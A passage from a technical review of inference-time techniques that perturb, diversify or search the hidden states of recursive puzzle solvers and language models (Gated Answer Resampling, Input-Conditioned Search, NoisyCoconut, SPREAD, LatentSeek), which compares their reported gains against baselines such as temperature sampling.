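Replacing y works much better than replacing z, even though both replacements cover the same cells and turn the vectors by the same angle, about 90°. Replacing y removed 57% of the Sudoku failures and 22% of the pencil-puzzle failures that remained after continuing the run without a replacement, compared with 2% and 4% for replacing z. Illouz concludes that the failure lies in the run's answer state, y.

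Part of the benefit comes from erasing the old answer, and the rest comes from the random directions. Resetting y to its usual starting value in the open cells, with no randomness, removed 27% of the remaining failures on Sudoku and 10% on pencil puzzles.

Illouz argues that the model largely recomputes z from the puzzle and y, so a change to z fades, while a wrong y keeps pulling z back. To test this, Illouz ran perturbed and unperturbed copies and compared their reasoning states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Replacing z in every grid cell reduced the similarity to 0, but it recovered to 0.83 one step later. Replacing y in the open cells did not change z at first, but one step later the similarity of z had fallen to 0.57.

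However, z does not recover completely. By the end of the first retry on Sudoku, replacing z had changed about as much of the grid as replacing y. Of the 140 retried puzzles, replacing z had solved 48 on average and replacing y had solved 50, compared with 38 for the unperturbed copy. After 16 retries, replacing y had solved 125, while replacing z had solved 105, about the same as the 104 solved without a perturbation. A changed z can therefore redirect a run, but changing it repeatedly adds little to the benefit of extra time.

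### Gated Answer Resampling

Illouz turned these findings into a method called Gated Answer Resampling. It restarts only the puzzles that the gate rejects, with fresh random vectors for y in the open cells. After 16 retries, restarting did about as well as continuing, and its retries can run in parallel because they don't depend on one another.

With up to 64 retries, the method raised accuracy from 85.9% to 99.4% on Sudoku and from 68.8% to 85.6% on the pencil puzzles. It solved 96% of the Sudoku puzzles and 54% of the pencil puzzles that the model had initially failed. Under the same harness, restarts with noise added to z at every step, as in Probabilistic TRM, solved 85% and 33%.

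The gate's errors are of two kinds. It can accept a wrong grid, which then gets no retry, or reject a correct one, which puts a right answer at risk:

| Test set | Failures the gate sent for retries | Correct grids the gate sent for retries |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, 1,000 puzzles | 140 of 141 | 0 of 859 |
| Pencil puzzles, validation | 84 of 96 | 0 of 212 |
| Pencil puzzles, separate test | 15 of 16 | 1 of 33 |

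The missed failures cluster in particular puzzle types. The gate caught 98% of failures on sudoku but only 67% on nurikabe, a shading puzzle. The same score also determines when to stop retrying, so each retry is another chance to accept a wrong grid. At least 15 of the 84 retried pencil puzzles ended with a wrong grid accepted, compared with fewer than 5 of the 140 sudokus.

On average, Gated Answer Resampling used as much compute as 2.03 standard runs per Sudoku and 7.08 per pencil puzzle. Probabilistic TRM, with its published budgets and no gate, used the compute of 400 and 300 standard runs and reached 98.6% and 80.0% accuracy on Illouz's models. That is 197 and 42 times as much compute, but most of the difference comes from the gate and from stopping early. When Illouz ran Probabilistic TRM under the shared harness with the same budgets, it used the compute of 8.65 and 42.25 standard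 runs, or 4.3 and 6.0 times as much as Gated Answer Resampling, and its accuracy was 98.5% and 82.1%.

The gate also prevented regressions. Without it, the largest Probabilistic TRM configuration failed to solve about 10 of the 212 pencil puzzles that the standard run had solved, but it solved all 212 with the gate on. Illouz used one trained model per benchmark and did not test mazes, where the halting score is a weaker guide.

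### Failed states and fresh starts

Shi and colleagues worked with a harder set of failures, 4,320 Sudokus that one trained model still got wrong after an average budget of 6,400 steps per puzzle. On 239 of these, the state had almost stopped moving and decoded to a wrong grid. On 4,073, it was still moving irregularly. The other eight fitted neither description.

For the 239 resting failures, they added Gaussian noise to the saved final state and ran the model for another 64 steps. They tried 16 random draws at each of seven noise sizes, the largest as long as the state vector itself. Every run ended on the same wrong grid as before, and none passed through a correct one. For the moving failures, only 0.13% of runs at the largest noise size ended on a valid solution.

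Adding noise to the fresh initial state rescued some of the same puzzles. But when the researchers perturbed the answer state at different points in a run, the rescue rate dropped sharply after only two steps. This agrees with Sghaier and colleagues' earlier finding that noise matters most at the start.

The researchers also tested directed edits. For each puzzle, they used the known solution to compute which small changes to the state would reduce the error in the next grid, and followed that direction for 30 optimisation steps. These edits fixed failures that random noise had not. Changing the state could therefore correct at least some of those failures, but random draws in a space of tens of thousands of dimensions had little chance of finding a change that worked. Because this method needs the answer in advance, it can only serve as a diagnostic test.

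### Input-Conditioned Search

The model reads the puzzle again at every supervision step, so changing the puzzle changes the rule that updates the hidden state. Shi and colleagues use this in Input-Conditioned Search, which leaves the weights alone and tries different versions of the input:

1. Run the model on the original puzzle and accept its answer if the halting score is above zero.
2. Otherwise, find the open cells where the model's two likeliest values are closest, and write an alternative value into one of them as if it were a clue.
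3. Restart from the usual initial state and run 16 steps with this extra clue.
4. Rank the results by whether they respect the clues and then by halting score, and add further guesses to the most promising ones.
5. If no answer qualifies, restate the original puzzle, for example by renaming digits or rotating a maze, and translate the model's answer back.

Classical constraint solvers also guess a value and follow its consequences, but here the network works out those consequences. A wrong guess won't necessarily ruin the result, because the model can ignore the added clue when it produces its grid.

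The researchers compared random noise with single-cell guesses, allowing at most eight guesses per puzzle. The guesses rescued more failures than any perturbation that did not use labels, including noise at a fresh start. The researchers used a checker to count a puzzle as rescued if any attempt was correct, so the comparison does not test how to choose an answer.

A guess helps mainly by supplying correct information. The model made 3,824 guesses on the 239 resting failures. Of these, 602 matched the solution, and 225 of the puzzles had at least one correct guess. From a fresh start, 74% of the correct guesses led to a right answer, compared with 10% of the incorrect ones. From the saved failed state, no guess led to a right answer, even though each guess stayed in place as an extra clue for 512 steps.

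Rearranging a puzzle's rows, columns or blocks helps the solver, even though it adds no information. Trying eight rearrangements rescued 54% of the resting failures when the solver started fresh, but none when it continued from the failed state. Much of this effect comes from the first step. When the solver was given the rearranged puzzle for one step and then the original, individual attempts succeeded 34.6% of the time, almost the same as the 35.4% for keeping the rearranged puzzle throughout.

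### How a changed input removes a wrong fixed point

Take the one-number rule that explained basins earlier and add a number b, which stands for the input:

x ← tanh(2x + b)

With b = 0, the right answer stays at +0.96, the wrong one at −0.96 and the boundary at 0. Raising b to 0.3 moves the wrong answer to −0.91 and the boundary to −0.31. At about b = 0.53, the wrong answer and the boundary meet at −0.71 and disappear, so every starting value leads to the right answer. With b = 0.6 and no noise, a run that starts at −0.96 passes zero on its twelfth update.

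Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Shi and colleagues produced computer-assisted proofs that it happens in trained networks. They used much smaller models, with states of 256 or 512 numbers, on 4×4 Sudokus. They gradually blended the original input into one with an extra clue, and in 51 cases proved that a stable wrong answer met an unstable point and vanished. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of the collision, so another wrong answer may still exist when the blend is complete.

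The evidence for the full-size models is numerical. In one maze, the wrong fixed point disappeared when the input was about 80% of the way to the changed version. In one Sudoku, the path of wrong fixed points folded back twice and then continued, so a stable wrong answer remained even when the input had fully changed.

Most rescues of resting Sudoku failures seem to work without eliminating the wrong fixed point. When the researchers added a guess and continued from the failed state, 98% of the runs ended at rest on the same wrong grid. A fresh start can still succeed, as the example with b = 0.3 shows. The wrong answer still exists at −0.91, and a run that begins there stays there, but a run that begins at −0.2 now reaches the right answer because the boundary has moved past it. In mazes, by contrast, restating the puzzle rescued the model in 44% of attempts from the failed state and 72%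 from a fresh start.

### Accuracy with and without a checker

Shi and colleagues compared the methods under two conditions. In one, a checker tested candidate answers against the puzzle's rules, and in the other, each method relied on its own scores. The results are averages over three trained models, and any valid solution counts as correct:

| Puzzle | Standard run | Probabilistic TRM, no checker | Probabilistic TRM, checker | Input-Conditioned Search, no checker | Input-Conditioned Search, checker |
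|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Light-Up | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nurikabe | 83.8% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 88.4% | 95.9% |
| Tapa | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 95.9% |
| Heyawake | 86.4% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 94.5% | 99.1% |

A checker raises Probabilistic TRM's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in these tests. On tapa, the noisy rollouts contain a correct answer for only 76.4% of the puzzles, so even perfect selection could not do better. Input-Conditioned Search finds many more correct answers, and picking them out becomes the harder part. Without a checker, its accuracy is 9.2 points lower on tapa and 7.5 points lower on nurikabe. Some of this difference arises because the search tries up to 96 guesses with a checker and 24 without one.

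Choosing from more candidates can make the final answer worse. Running the unperturbed model for 6,400 steps and returning the grid with the highest halting score along the way lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 85.1% on mazes and from 72.8% to 67.7% on tapa. A longer run gives the model more chances to produce a wrong grid that scores higher than a correct one.

Input-Conditioned Search also uses little computation, at about 60 steps per Sudoku against 6,400 for Probabilistic TRM. As in Illouz's comparison, much of the reduction comes from stopping early, since Probabilistic TRM ran its full budget on every puzzle. Gated Answer Resampling reached 99.4% with about 32 steps per Sudoku, but on a different trained model. Shi and colleagues did not compare against it, so it is unclear which method makes better use of the same computation.

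### Why the results differ

The claims that noise rescues most failures and that it rescues almost none are based on different sets of puzzles. Sghaier and colleagues, like Illouz, start from every puzzle the model gets wrong after 16 steps, which on Sudoku includes many unfinished runs. Shi and colleagues first gave the model hundreds of times as long, so their set contains only puzzles it still got wrong. They also added noise at the end of a run, while Probabilistic TRM adds it from the first step.

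The edits also differ. Shi and colleagues added noise to the failed state, which kept much of the wrong answer even at the largest noise size, while Illouz replaced the answer vectors in the open cells with random ones. Illouz's replacement solved about 21 of the 37 Sudokus that were still unsolved after 16 retries without an edit. But the model had run for at most 272 steps on those puzzles, so they may have been easier than the ones Shi and colleagues studied. Replacing the answer vectors on Shi and colleagues' puzzles would show whether erasing the answer can free a state that has stopped changing.

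Results also vary between trained copies of the model. On the same 49 pencil puzzles, Probabilistic TRM gained 28.6 points in Sghaier and colleagues' tests and 10.2 points on Illouz's model. Illouz had to reconstruct their training data from the published description, and the best noise scale for the resulting model was several times larger than theirs. The maze results are harder to reconcile, because Shi and colleagues report using the same settings as Sghaier and colleagues, and the two groups' unperturbed models differed by less than a point. Sghaier and colleagues found a valid shortest path among 100 rollouts for 98.0% of the mazes, while Shi and colleagues found one for 92.4%.

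Training a different model is an alternative to perturbing an existing one. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) trains a recursive model to lower an "energy", a number that the model computes for its own state, and returns the sample with the lowest energy. It reached 99.9% on Sudoku-Extreme, about the same as the best search methods. It reached 88.3% on Maze-Hard, but its test required one particular shortest path, so this score is not comparable with the 99.1% for Input-Conditioned Search.

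The small puzzle models also outscore much larger language models on these tasks. In Shi and colleagues' tests on 60 pencil puzzles, Input-Conditioned Search solved 91.7% without a checker, while the best language model they tried, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 78.3% with one attempt per puzzle. The small models have trained on thousands of examples of the same puzzle types and can do nothing else, whereas the language model is a general-purpose system.

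## Adding noise and forcing diversity in language models

Sampling at a positive temperature already gives a language model varied answers, so a perturbation is worth using only if it beats ordinary sampling with the same number of runs. The Tiny Recursive Model had no comparable sampling baseline for noise to beat.

Researchers have tried two main approaches. NoisyCoconut adds random noise to a hidden state and answers only when several runs agree. SPREAD generates several solutions side by side and pushes their hidden states apart.

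### Feeding a hidden state back with noise

*NoisyCoconut* builds on Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which trains a language model to do part of its reasoning without writing words. Instead of choosing a token at each step, Coconut feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input. NoisyCoconut does the same with models that have had no training for it:

1. Run the model on the question and keep the last hidden state, h.
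2. Add Gaussian noise to h and feed the result back as the next input, which produces a new h.
3. Continue for up to eight steps, then have the model write its answer as text.
4. Do all this five times with different noise and count how many answers match.
5. Return the most common answer if enough runs agree on it, and otherwise abstain.

The second step follows this rule:

```
h ← f(h + ε)        ε drawn from a Gaussian of scale σ
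σ = σ₀ · e^(−λt)    at step t
```

Here f is one pass through the model, σ₀ is the starting scale of the noise, and λ sets how quickly the noise fades. Another factor adjusts the noise when the hidden state becomes longer or shorter than its recent average. The rule adds fresh noise at every step, but the researchers say that in their main experiments they added it only to the first hidden state.

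A model without Coconut's training has never received its own last hidden state as an input. One of the five models tested, gpt-oss-20B, produced degenerate text at every noise level when given this input, so the researchers fed back the hidden state from its first layer instead.

### Accuracy against noise scale

To choose a noise level, the researchers varied the length of the noise from zero to 50 times that of the hidden state. As the noise grew, accuracy barely changed at first, then fell steeply and levelled off near random guessing. An S-shaped curve fitted the results closely for every model. They chose σ₀ = 0.2, which makes the noise a fifth as long as the state and turns the state by about 11°. At this level, accuracy was within 2–5% of its unperturbed value.

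The flat part of the curve fits the earlier finding that later layers absorb small changes to a hidden state. Individual answers may still change, with rescues and regressions cancelling out. No noise level on the curve appears to make a single run much better. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, a single noisy run of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.0%, compared with 71.0% without noise.

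Drawing this curve requires reference answers, so the choice of noise scale relied on labels even though NoisyCoconut trains nothing.

### What the 95.2% result means

In the best-known result, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on GSM8K goes from 62.0% to 95.2%. The second figure covers only the questions on which all five runs agreed, which the paper reports as 31.4% of the total. The system therefore answered about 30% of all questions correctly (0.952 × 0.314), less than half the share the model gets right in a single run.

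The appendix lists how many questions fell into each category of agreement. For this model, the categories add up to 800 questions, although the researchers report sampling 1,000. Out of 800, the answer rate would be 39%, and the share of all questions answered correctly would be 37%. The following table gives the GSM8K counts for the three models whose single-run and five-run results cover the same number of questions:

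| Model | Questions counted | Right in a single run | Right with five noisy runs, always answering | Answered when all five agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 900 | 639 | 704 | 514 | 469 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 800 | 507 | 596 | 311 | 291 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800 | 496 | 537 | 314 | 299 |

If the DeepSeek model must answer every question, the five noisy runs raise its accuracy from 62.0% to 67.1%. The rest of the rise to 95.2% comes from declining to answer questions where the runs disagreed.

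Abstaining can still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good. Compared with always answering from five runs, answering only when all five agree loses 238 right answers and avoids 248 wrong ones. Under a less strict rule that requires only four matching answers, the model answers 424 questions and gets 92% of them right.

A model can repeat the same error, so agreement among its answers doesn't always mean they are right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, gpt-oss-20B gave the same answer every time on 430 questions and was right on 39% of them. Its accuracy in a single run was 37%, so agreement barely indicated whether an answer was right.

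### Five runs without noise

The appendix to *NoisyCoconut* includes a comparison that nearly controls for compute. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single run scored 71.0%, five runs without noise scored 76.4%, and five runs with noise at 0.2 scored 78.2%. Running the model five times therefore accounts for 5.4 of the 7.2 points gained, and the noise accounts for the other 1.8, or about 16 of the 900 questions counted. Increasing the noise to 0.5 lowered the score slightly, to 77.8%.

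The five noiseless runs presumably differed because of token sampling, since they would have been identical if the model had always taken its most likely token. This makes them a reasonable stand-in for ordinary sampling, but the comparison covers one model and one benchmark, and both methods had to answer every question. The researchers did not test the obvious alternative to their main method, which is to sample five answers at an ordinary temperature and abstain unless all five match. The 95.2% is therefore evidence that agreement is useful on these problems, but it doesn't show that agreement between noisy hidden states is better than agreement between ordinary samples.

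### Noise in models trained to reason without words

Noise might work better in models that have learned to reason in hidden states. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tested this on GSM8K with several such models, including CODI and PCCoT. Each model turns a question into a single vector "thought" before answering. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the thought, choosing the largest scale that kept single-run accuracy within two points of the noiseless result on 500 validation questions.

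The noise changed the answer to between a fifth and a half of the questions, but rarely from wrong to right. With 16 noisy runs per question, pass@16 was at most five points above the noiseless accuracy, and a majority vote never beat a single noiseless run. About half of the mistakes that CODI and PCCoT made without noise came back in all 16 noisy runs.

The same researchers also trained a model to generate its thoughts from random noise, so that different draws would lead to different reasoning. Its accuracy with one fixed draw was 61.2%, and its pass@16 was 77.8%. Only 6% of its mistakes recurred in every run, and voting added 3.3 points. As with the puzzle solvers, training seems to determine how much a random change at inference can help.

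*GTS* (2026) similarly concludes that noise with a fixed, hand-chosen scale explores too little when weak and scatters the runs too widely when strong. GTS (Gaussian Thought Sampler) therefore trains a component to predict which noise distribution to draw from, given the current hidden state. The training uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, so it needs labelled data.

### Random vectors in the prompt

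*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) adds randomness to the input rather than to the hidden states. It appends to the question 10 to 20 random vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance as the model's token vectors. Later tokens can attend to these vectors as they would to words.

Their influence fades as the answer grows. If a token can attend to L random vectors and n real tokens, the share of its attention that goes to the random ones is

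L / (L + n·e^g)

where g measures how much more strongly it attends to a typical real token than to a random vector. With L = 20 and g = 0, the random vectors get 17% of the attention when there are 100 real tokens and 1% when there are 2,000. In the researchers' measurements, g also tended to rise during generation, which speeds up the decline. The method therefore disturbs the start of a solution most, much as noise in the recursive puzzle solvers had most of its effect in the early steps.

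Raising the temperature cannot reproduce this change exactly, because it keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, and the random vectors change that order. For the first token of an answer, the rank correlation between the order with the vectors and the model's usual order was 0.71, where 1 would mean no change in order. The overall shift in probabilities was also larger than at temperature 2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 73.3% with the random vectors and 20.8% at temperature 2. However, the high temperature applied to every token, whereas the vectors mostly affect the early ones.

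The pass@16 comparison is more informative. With a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, combining fresh random vectors with sampling at temperature 1 gave 92.8% on MATH-500, compared with 91.8% for sampling alone. On AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the combination solved 11 problems, against 6 for sampling alone at temperature 1 and 7 at the best temperature tried. Using the same random vectors in all 16 runs solved 9, so three problems of the five-problem gain over sampling at temperature 1 could be had without adding differences between runs, though the numbers are too small to support much.

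A larger test covered 32,737 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in four ordinary attempts. In eight new runs per problem, the model solved 49.7% of them at least once with random vectors and 23.8% without. The choice of problems favours the new method, because it leaves out most of those that the model solves without random vectors but would fail with them.

When the researchers placed the vectors before the question instead of after it, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K fell from 85.8% to 76.3%. Some of the largest gains came when a model received its question in a chat format it had not been trained on. In one such case, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 34.4% to 61.6%. The vectors may have partly made up for the wrong format, which is a different benefit from varied reasoning.

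### Pushing parallel solutions apart

Independent noise doesn't guarantee that runs will differ, since several can drift the same way. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPREAD, a method that computes the changes jointly instead. SPREAD generates N solutions to the same problem in parallel. After 100 tokens, it uses the latest hidden states from all the solutions to compute a separate steering vector for each one. It adds these vectors to the hidden states of the following tokens, and recomputes the vectors after 600, 1,100 and 1,600 tokens.

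If the columns of a matrix H are the N hidden states after the pushes, SPREAD looks for the pushes that maximise

log det(I + HᵀH)

where I is the identity matrix. The entries of HᵀH are the dot products between pairs of states. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c,

```
I + HᵀH = [ 2  c ]        det = 4 − c²
          [ c  2 ]
```

The determinant rises from 3.19 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.9) to its maximum of 4 when they are at right angles (a cosine of 0).

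The determinant adds up the squared volumes spanned by every subset of the vectors, counting the empty subset as 1. In the example, each vector contributes its squared length of 1, and the pair contributes the squared area of the parallelogram between them, 1 − c², for a total of 4 − c². Counting every subset prevents the method from doing well by pushing one solution far away and leaving the others bunched together.

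Longer vectors also increase the determinant. Doubling the length of both vectors at a cosine of 0.9 raises it from 3.19 to 12.04, far more than turning them to right angles would. SPREAD therefore limits the length of each push v:

‖v‖² = C‖h‖ / p

Here p is the number of components in the hidden state, and C is a constant the researchers set to 1 or 10. Ho Khanh and colleagues prove that the best pushes always use the whole allowance. The search adjusts one push at a time and can stop at a solution that isn't the best overall. It takes less than 1.8 seconds for 32 solutions, even with 16,384 components per state.

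The limit makes the pushes very small. In the models tested, which have 1,536 components per hidden state, a push to a state of length 100 can have a length of at most about 0.26 when C = 1 and about 0.81 when C = 10. Both are less than 1% of the state's length, compared with 20% for the noise in NoisyCoconut.

SPREAD changes the hidden states at the model's last layer. Like any edit after the final attention step, this can affect the solution only through the choice of the next token. SPREAD therefore works much like a slight adjustment to each solution's token probabilities, and it starts only after the first 100 tokens, by which point many solutions will already have settled on an approach.

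### SPREAD against temperature sampling

Ho Khanh and colleagues compared SPREAD with ordinary sampling at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. They used two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one general and one specialised in mathematics, and measured pass@N on AIME24, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad problems. They tested two values of C, which gave 60 comparisons in total. SPREAD scored higher in 39, the same in 7 and lower in 14.

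The researchers write that SPREAD with at least one of the two values of C "consistently performs at least as well" as ordinary sampling. But in three of the 30 combinations of model, temperature and benchmark, SPREAD did worse than sampling with both values. With the mathematics model at temperature 1.0, for example, SPREAD scored 83.8% and 83.6% on MATH500, against 84.6% for sampling. With the same model at temperature 0.8, it scored 49.9% and 49.2% on OlympiadBench, against 51.0% for sampling.

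The most striking gains are on AIME24, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. At temperature 0.6, the general model scored 10.0% with SPREAD and 3.3% without it, or three problems solved instead of one. The researchers used one random seed throughout. Even a tiny change to the token probabilities can lead to a different sampled solution, so switching SPREAD on also amounts to drawing a new random sample.

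Someone using ordinary sampling would normally pick a good temperature, so a fairer comparison takes the best result for each method:

| Model | Benchmark | Sampling, best of 5 temperatures | SPREAD, best of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | AIME24 | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| General | MATH500 | 55.8% | 57.6% |
| General | OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 30.8% |
| Mathematics | AIME24 | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 84.6% | 85.4% |
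| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 51.0% | 52.3% |

On AIME24, SPREAD now leads by one problem for each model. On the larger benchmarks it leads by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but it had twice as many settings to choose from. For the general model on MATH500, changing the temperature alone moved the score from 42.8% to 55.8%, a much larger effect than adding SPREAD at any fixed temperature.

### What temperature can do alone

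Varying the temperature between runs is another way to diversify them when the aim is to find at least one correct solution. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They drew 1,024 solutions per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one at temperature zero. Pooling the solutions from all the temperatures gave a pass rate 7.3 points higher on average than 1,024 solutions at temperature 0.6.

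The pooled set takes about twelve times as much compute, so some of that gain could come from having more solutions. Wu and colleagues checked this for one model on the 2025 edition of the same mathematics competition. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 solutions at a single temperature produced a few more correct final answers, but a language model reviewing the reasoning judged those extra answers to be guesses. Spreading the solutions over different temperatures did solve more problems.

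They conclude that some hard questions can be solved only at particular temperatures. In their example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. This is weak evidence, because if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would still fail about 13% of the time.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (*One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, 2026) examined the same idea on four models and three benchmarks, with about 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. They found that a question's success rate usually has a single peak as the temperature changes. They also calculated the best division of K runs among the temperatures. It beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for some values of K, but most of this advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit K.

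A simplified case shows why mixing temperatures helps so little. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures. Each question is solved in 4% of runs at its own best temperature and almost never at the other's. A run at a compromise temperature solves either question 3% of the time. With 20 runs split evenly between the two best temperatures, each question gets 10 useful runs and a 34% chance of being solved. With all 20 runs at the compromise temperature, the chance is 46%. If the compromise rate were 1%, that chance would fall to 18%, and splitting would be better. Orly and colleagues show that when success rates are low, splitting helps only if the best rate is more than twice the compromise rate.

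Forcing diversity in hidden states involves the same trade-off. If a push moves one run away from a promising approach, another run has to make up for it by finding a solution the first would have missed. SPREAD's small pushes keep this loss small, but they also limit the possible gain.

Temperature also has the practical advantage of needing no access to the model's hidden states. Choosing a good value still takes some labelled questions, but they don't have to match the new task closely. When Orly and colleagues tuned the temperature on a mix of easy and hard questions very different from the one they tested on, the loss was usually below 10%. None of these studies compared NoisyCoconut or SPREAD with a temperature chosen this way for the number of runs.

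### Different hidden states, different reasoning

Ho Khanh and colleagues acknowledge that diverse hidden states do not always produce diverse reasoning. Two solutions can use different words, and so have different hidden states, while following the same argument to the same mistake. To check for differences in reasoning, they had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, count the distinct approaches in each set of solutions.

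On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, SPREAD barely changed the number of approaches per problem. For the general model at temperature 1.0, sampling produced 3.14 approaches per problem on MATH500, and SPREAD produced 3.14 or 3.21 depending on C. On OlympiadBench, sampling produced 6.14 and SPREAD produced 6.12 or 6.14.

The AIME24 results seem different. At temperature 0.8, the number of approaches rose from 3.60 with sampling to 6.83 with SPREAD. But as the temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.2, the sampling figures go from 6.67 to 3.60, 3.37, 6.17 and 2.97. A gradual change in temperature is unlikely to cause such large swings in both directions. Most of SPREAD's apparent advantage comes from the temperatures at which the sampling figure is unusually low.

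The researchers also tested the link between hidden states and approaches directly. For each question, they generated 16 solutions and repeatedly drew 8 of them at random. Sets whose hidden states spanned a larger volume tended to contain more distinct solutions, a statistically significant association. Volume is therefore some indication of variety, but this doesn't show that increasing the volume creates variety, because solutions that already follow different arguments will have different hidden states even if nothing pushes them apart.

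The evidence on this point is better for the random prompt vectors. *From Noise to Diversity* generated 300 solutions to each of 64 problems with and without the prompt vectors, and used a separate model to convert each solution into a vector representing its meaning. The average distance between solutions rose by a factor of 1.4, and it rose on 56 of the 64 problems. The solutions also formed more clearly separated groups, with about as much variation within each group as before. This measure uses the finished text rather than the states that the method disturbed, but it can still count a difference in detail as a difference in argument, a weakness that Ho Khanh and colleagues point out in measures of meaning generally.

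*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) goes further than SPREAD by pushing parallel runs apart at every token, on the grounds that ordinary samplers choose each run's tokens without regard to the other runs. Coordinating the runs could prevent duplicates, but variety alone is not enough. In the models trained to reason without words, noise changed the answers to up to half of the questions but produced few correct ones, because making runs differ does not identify which direction leads to a right answer.

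## Searching for hidden states that the model itself scores highly

Optimised edits use a score to search for a good change to the hidden states separately for each question, whereas random noise and forced diversity leave the direction of the change to chance. Because there is no reference answer, the score comes from the model itself or from a small classifier, so a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

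### LatentSeek

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduced LatentSeek, which searches over hidden states at a language model's last layer. (They are not the Li and colleagues who developed inference-time intervention.) It works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution as usual. LatentSeek keeps the last-layer hidden states behind the first part of it, usually the first 20% of the tokens.
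2. The model scores the solution on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 is best.
3. If the score is too low, LatentSeek shifts each stored state and converts the new states into tokens.
4. The model continues from those tokens to a new answer and scores it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the score passes a threshold, up to a limit of ten updates.

To produce the score, the model answers four true-or-false prompts about its own solution: whether the final answer is correct, whether the calculations are right, whether the solution addresses the question, and whether it ends in a definite answer.

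The update for the state z at position t is

z_t ← z_t + η · R · ∇ log p(x_t | z_t)

where x_t is the token that the state produced, R is the score and η sets the step size. This is a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning that needs only the value of the score and not its slope. The full version averages over many sampled solutions, but LatentSeek uses a single one, taking the likeliest token at each position.

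Because R is never positive, an update can only make the current tokens less likely. If a state gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1, the update moves the state away from A and towards B. It does this at every stored position, whether or not the token there contributed to the mistake. The optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps so that the first one is about as large for a score of −0.3 as for −1. The size of the score therefore matters little at first, and the score mainly determines when the updates stop.

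An experiment that fixed the score at −1 fits this reading. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.2% to 63.0%, close to the 61.6% for ordinary solutions. The researchers conclude that the score's guidance is essential. But fixing the score at −1 also removes the stopping rule, so every question gets all ten updates, including those the model had already answered correctly.

As with SPREAD's last-layer pushes, these changes affect the rest of the solution only through the tokens they produce, so LatentSeek is in effect a search over openings. The openings are often garbled. One solution that reached the right answer included the words "down step two andLet". The paper suggests that the best reasoning for a model need not resemble human reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the updates replace likely tokens with unlikely ones, and the model recovers once it returns to normal generation.

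### How much LatentSeek helps

The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and asked for answers in two formats, either inside a box command or in JSON, a structured data format. The table shows averages over models and formats. "Best of 3" means sampling three ordinary solutions and returning the one the model scores highest, which takes slightly more tokens than LatentSeek. The perfect scorer gives 0 if the answer matches the reference answer and −1 otherwise.

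| Benchmark | One ordinary solution | Best of 3 | LatentSeek | LatentSeek with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| MATH-500 | 53.3% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 75.5% |
| AIME24 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 8.6% | 13.0% |

The search in the last column uses the answer key to decide when to stop, so its score is closer to pass@11 (one initial solution and up to ten more) than to an accuracy a user could obtain. With the perfect scorer and up to 256 updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 82.8% on MATH-500. The researchers compare this with 81.8% for a method that draws 256 samples, but that method chooses among them with a trained scorer instead of the answer key.

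LatentSeek also beat the best of 10 ordinary solutions, which took at least five times as much computation. On GSM8K with JSON answers, its average lead was 10.5 points across five models, but only 3.9 points without the smallest one. The smallest model's accuracy was 7.7% with the best of 10 and 44.2% with LatentSeek. For that model and format, the researchers set the step size to 10, compared with 0.03 or 0.05 in all their other GSM8K tests.

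*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes some of LatentSeek's developers, later reran the official LatentSeek code and found a much smaller gain on GSM8K. With Llama-3.1-8B and boxed answers, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.6%, compared with 50.2% to 78.5% in the original test. The rerun allowed solutions twice as long and used its own rules for extracting answers, so much of the original gain may have come from repairing answers that were cut off or badly formatted. The original paper also reports 83.4% for the same model when the prompt includes a few worked examples, almost the same as LatentSeek's best result of 83.7%. On MATH-500, however, worked examples gave only 42.5%, against 54.6% for LatentSeek.

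### Moving the search to a middle layer

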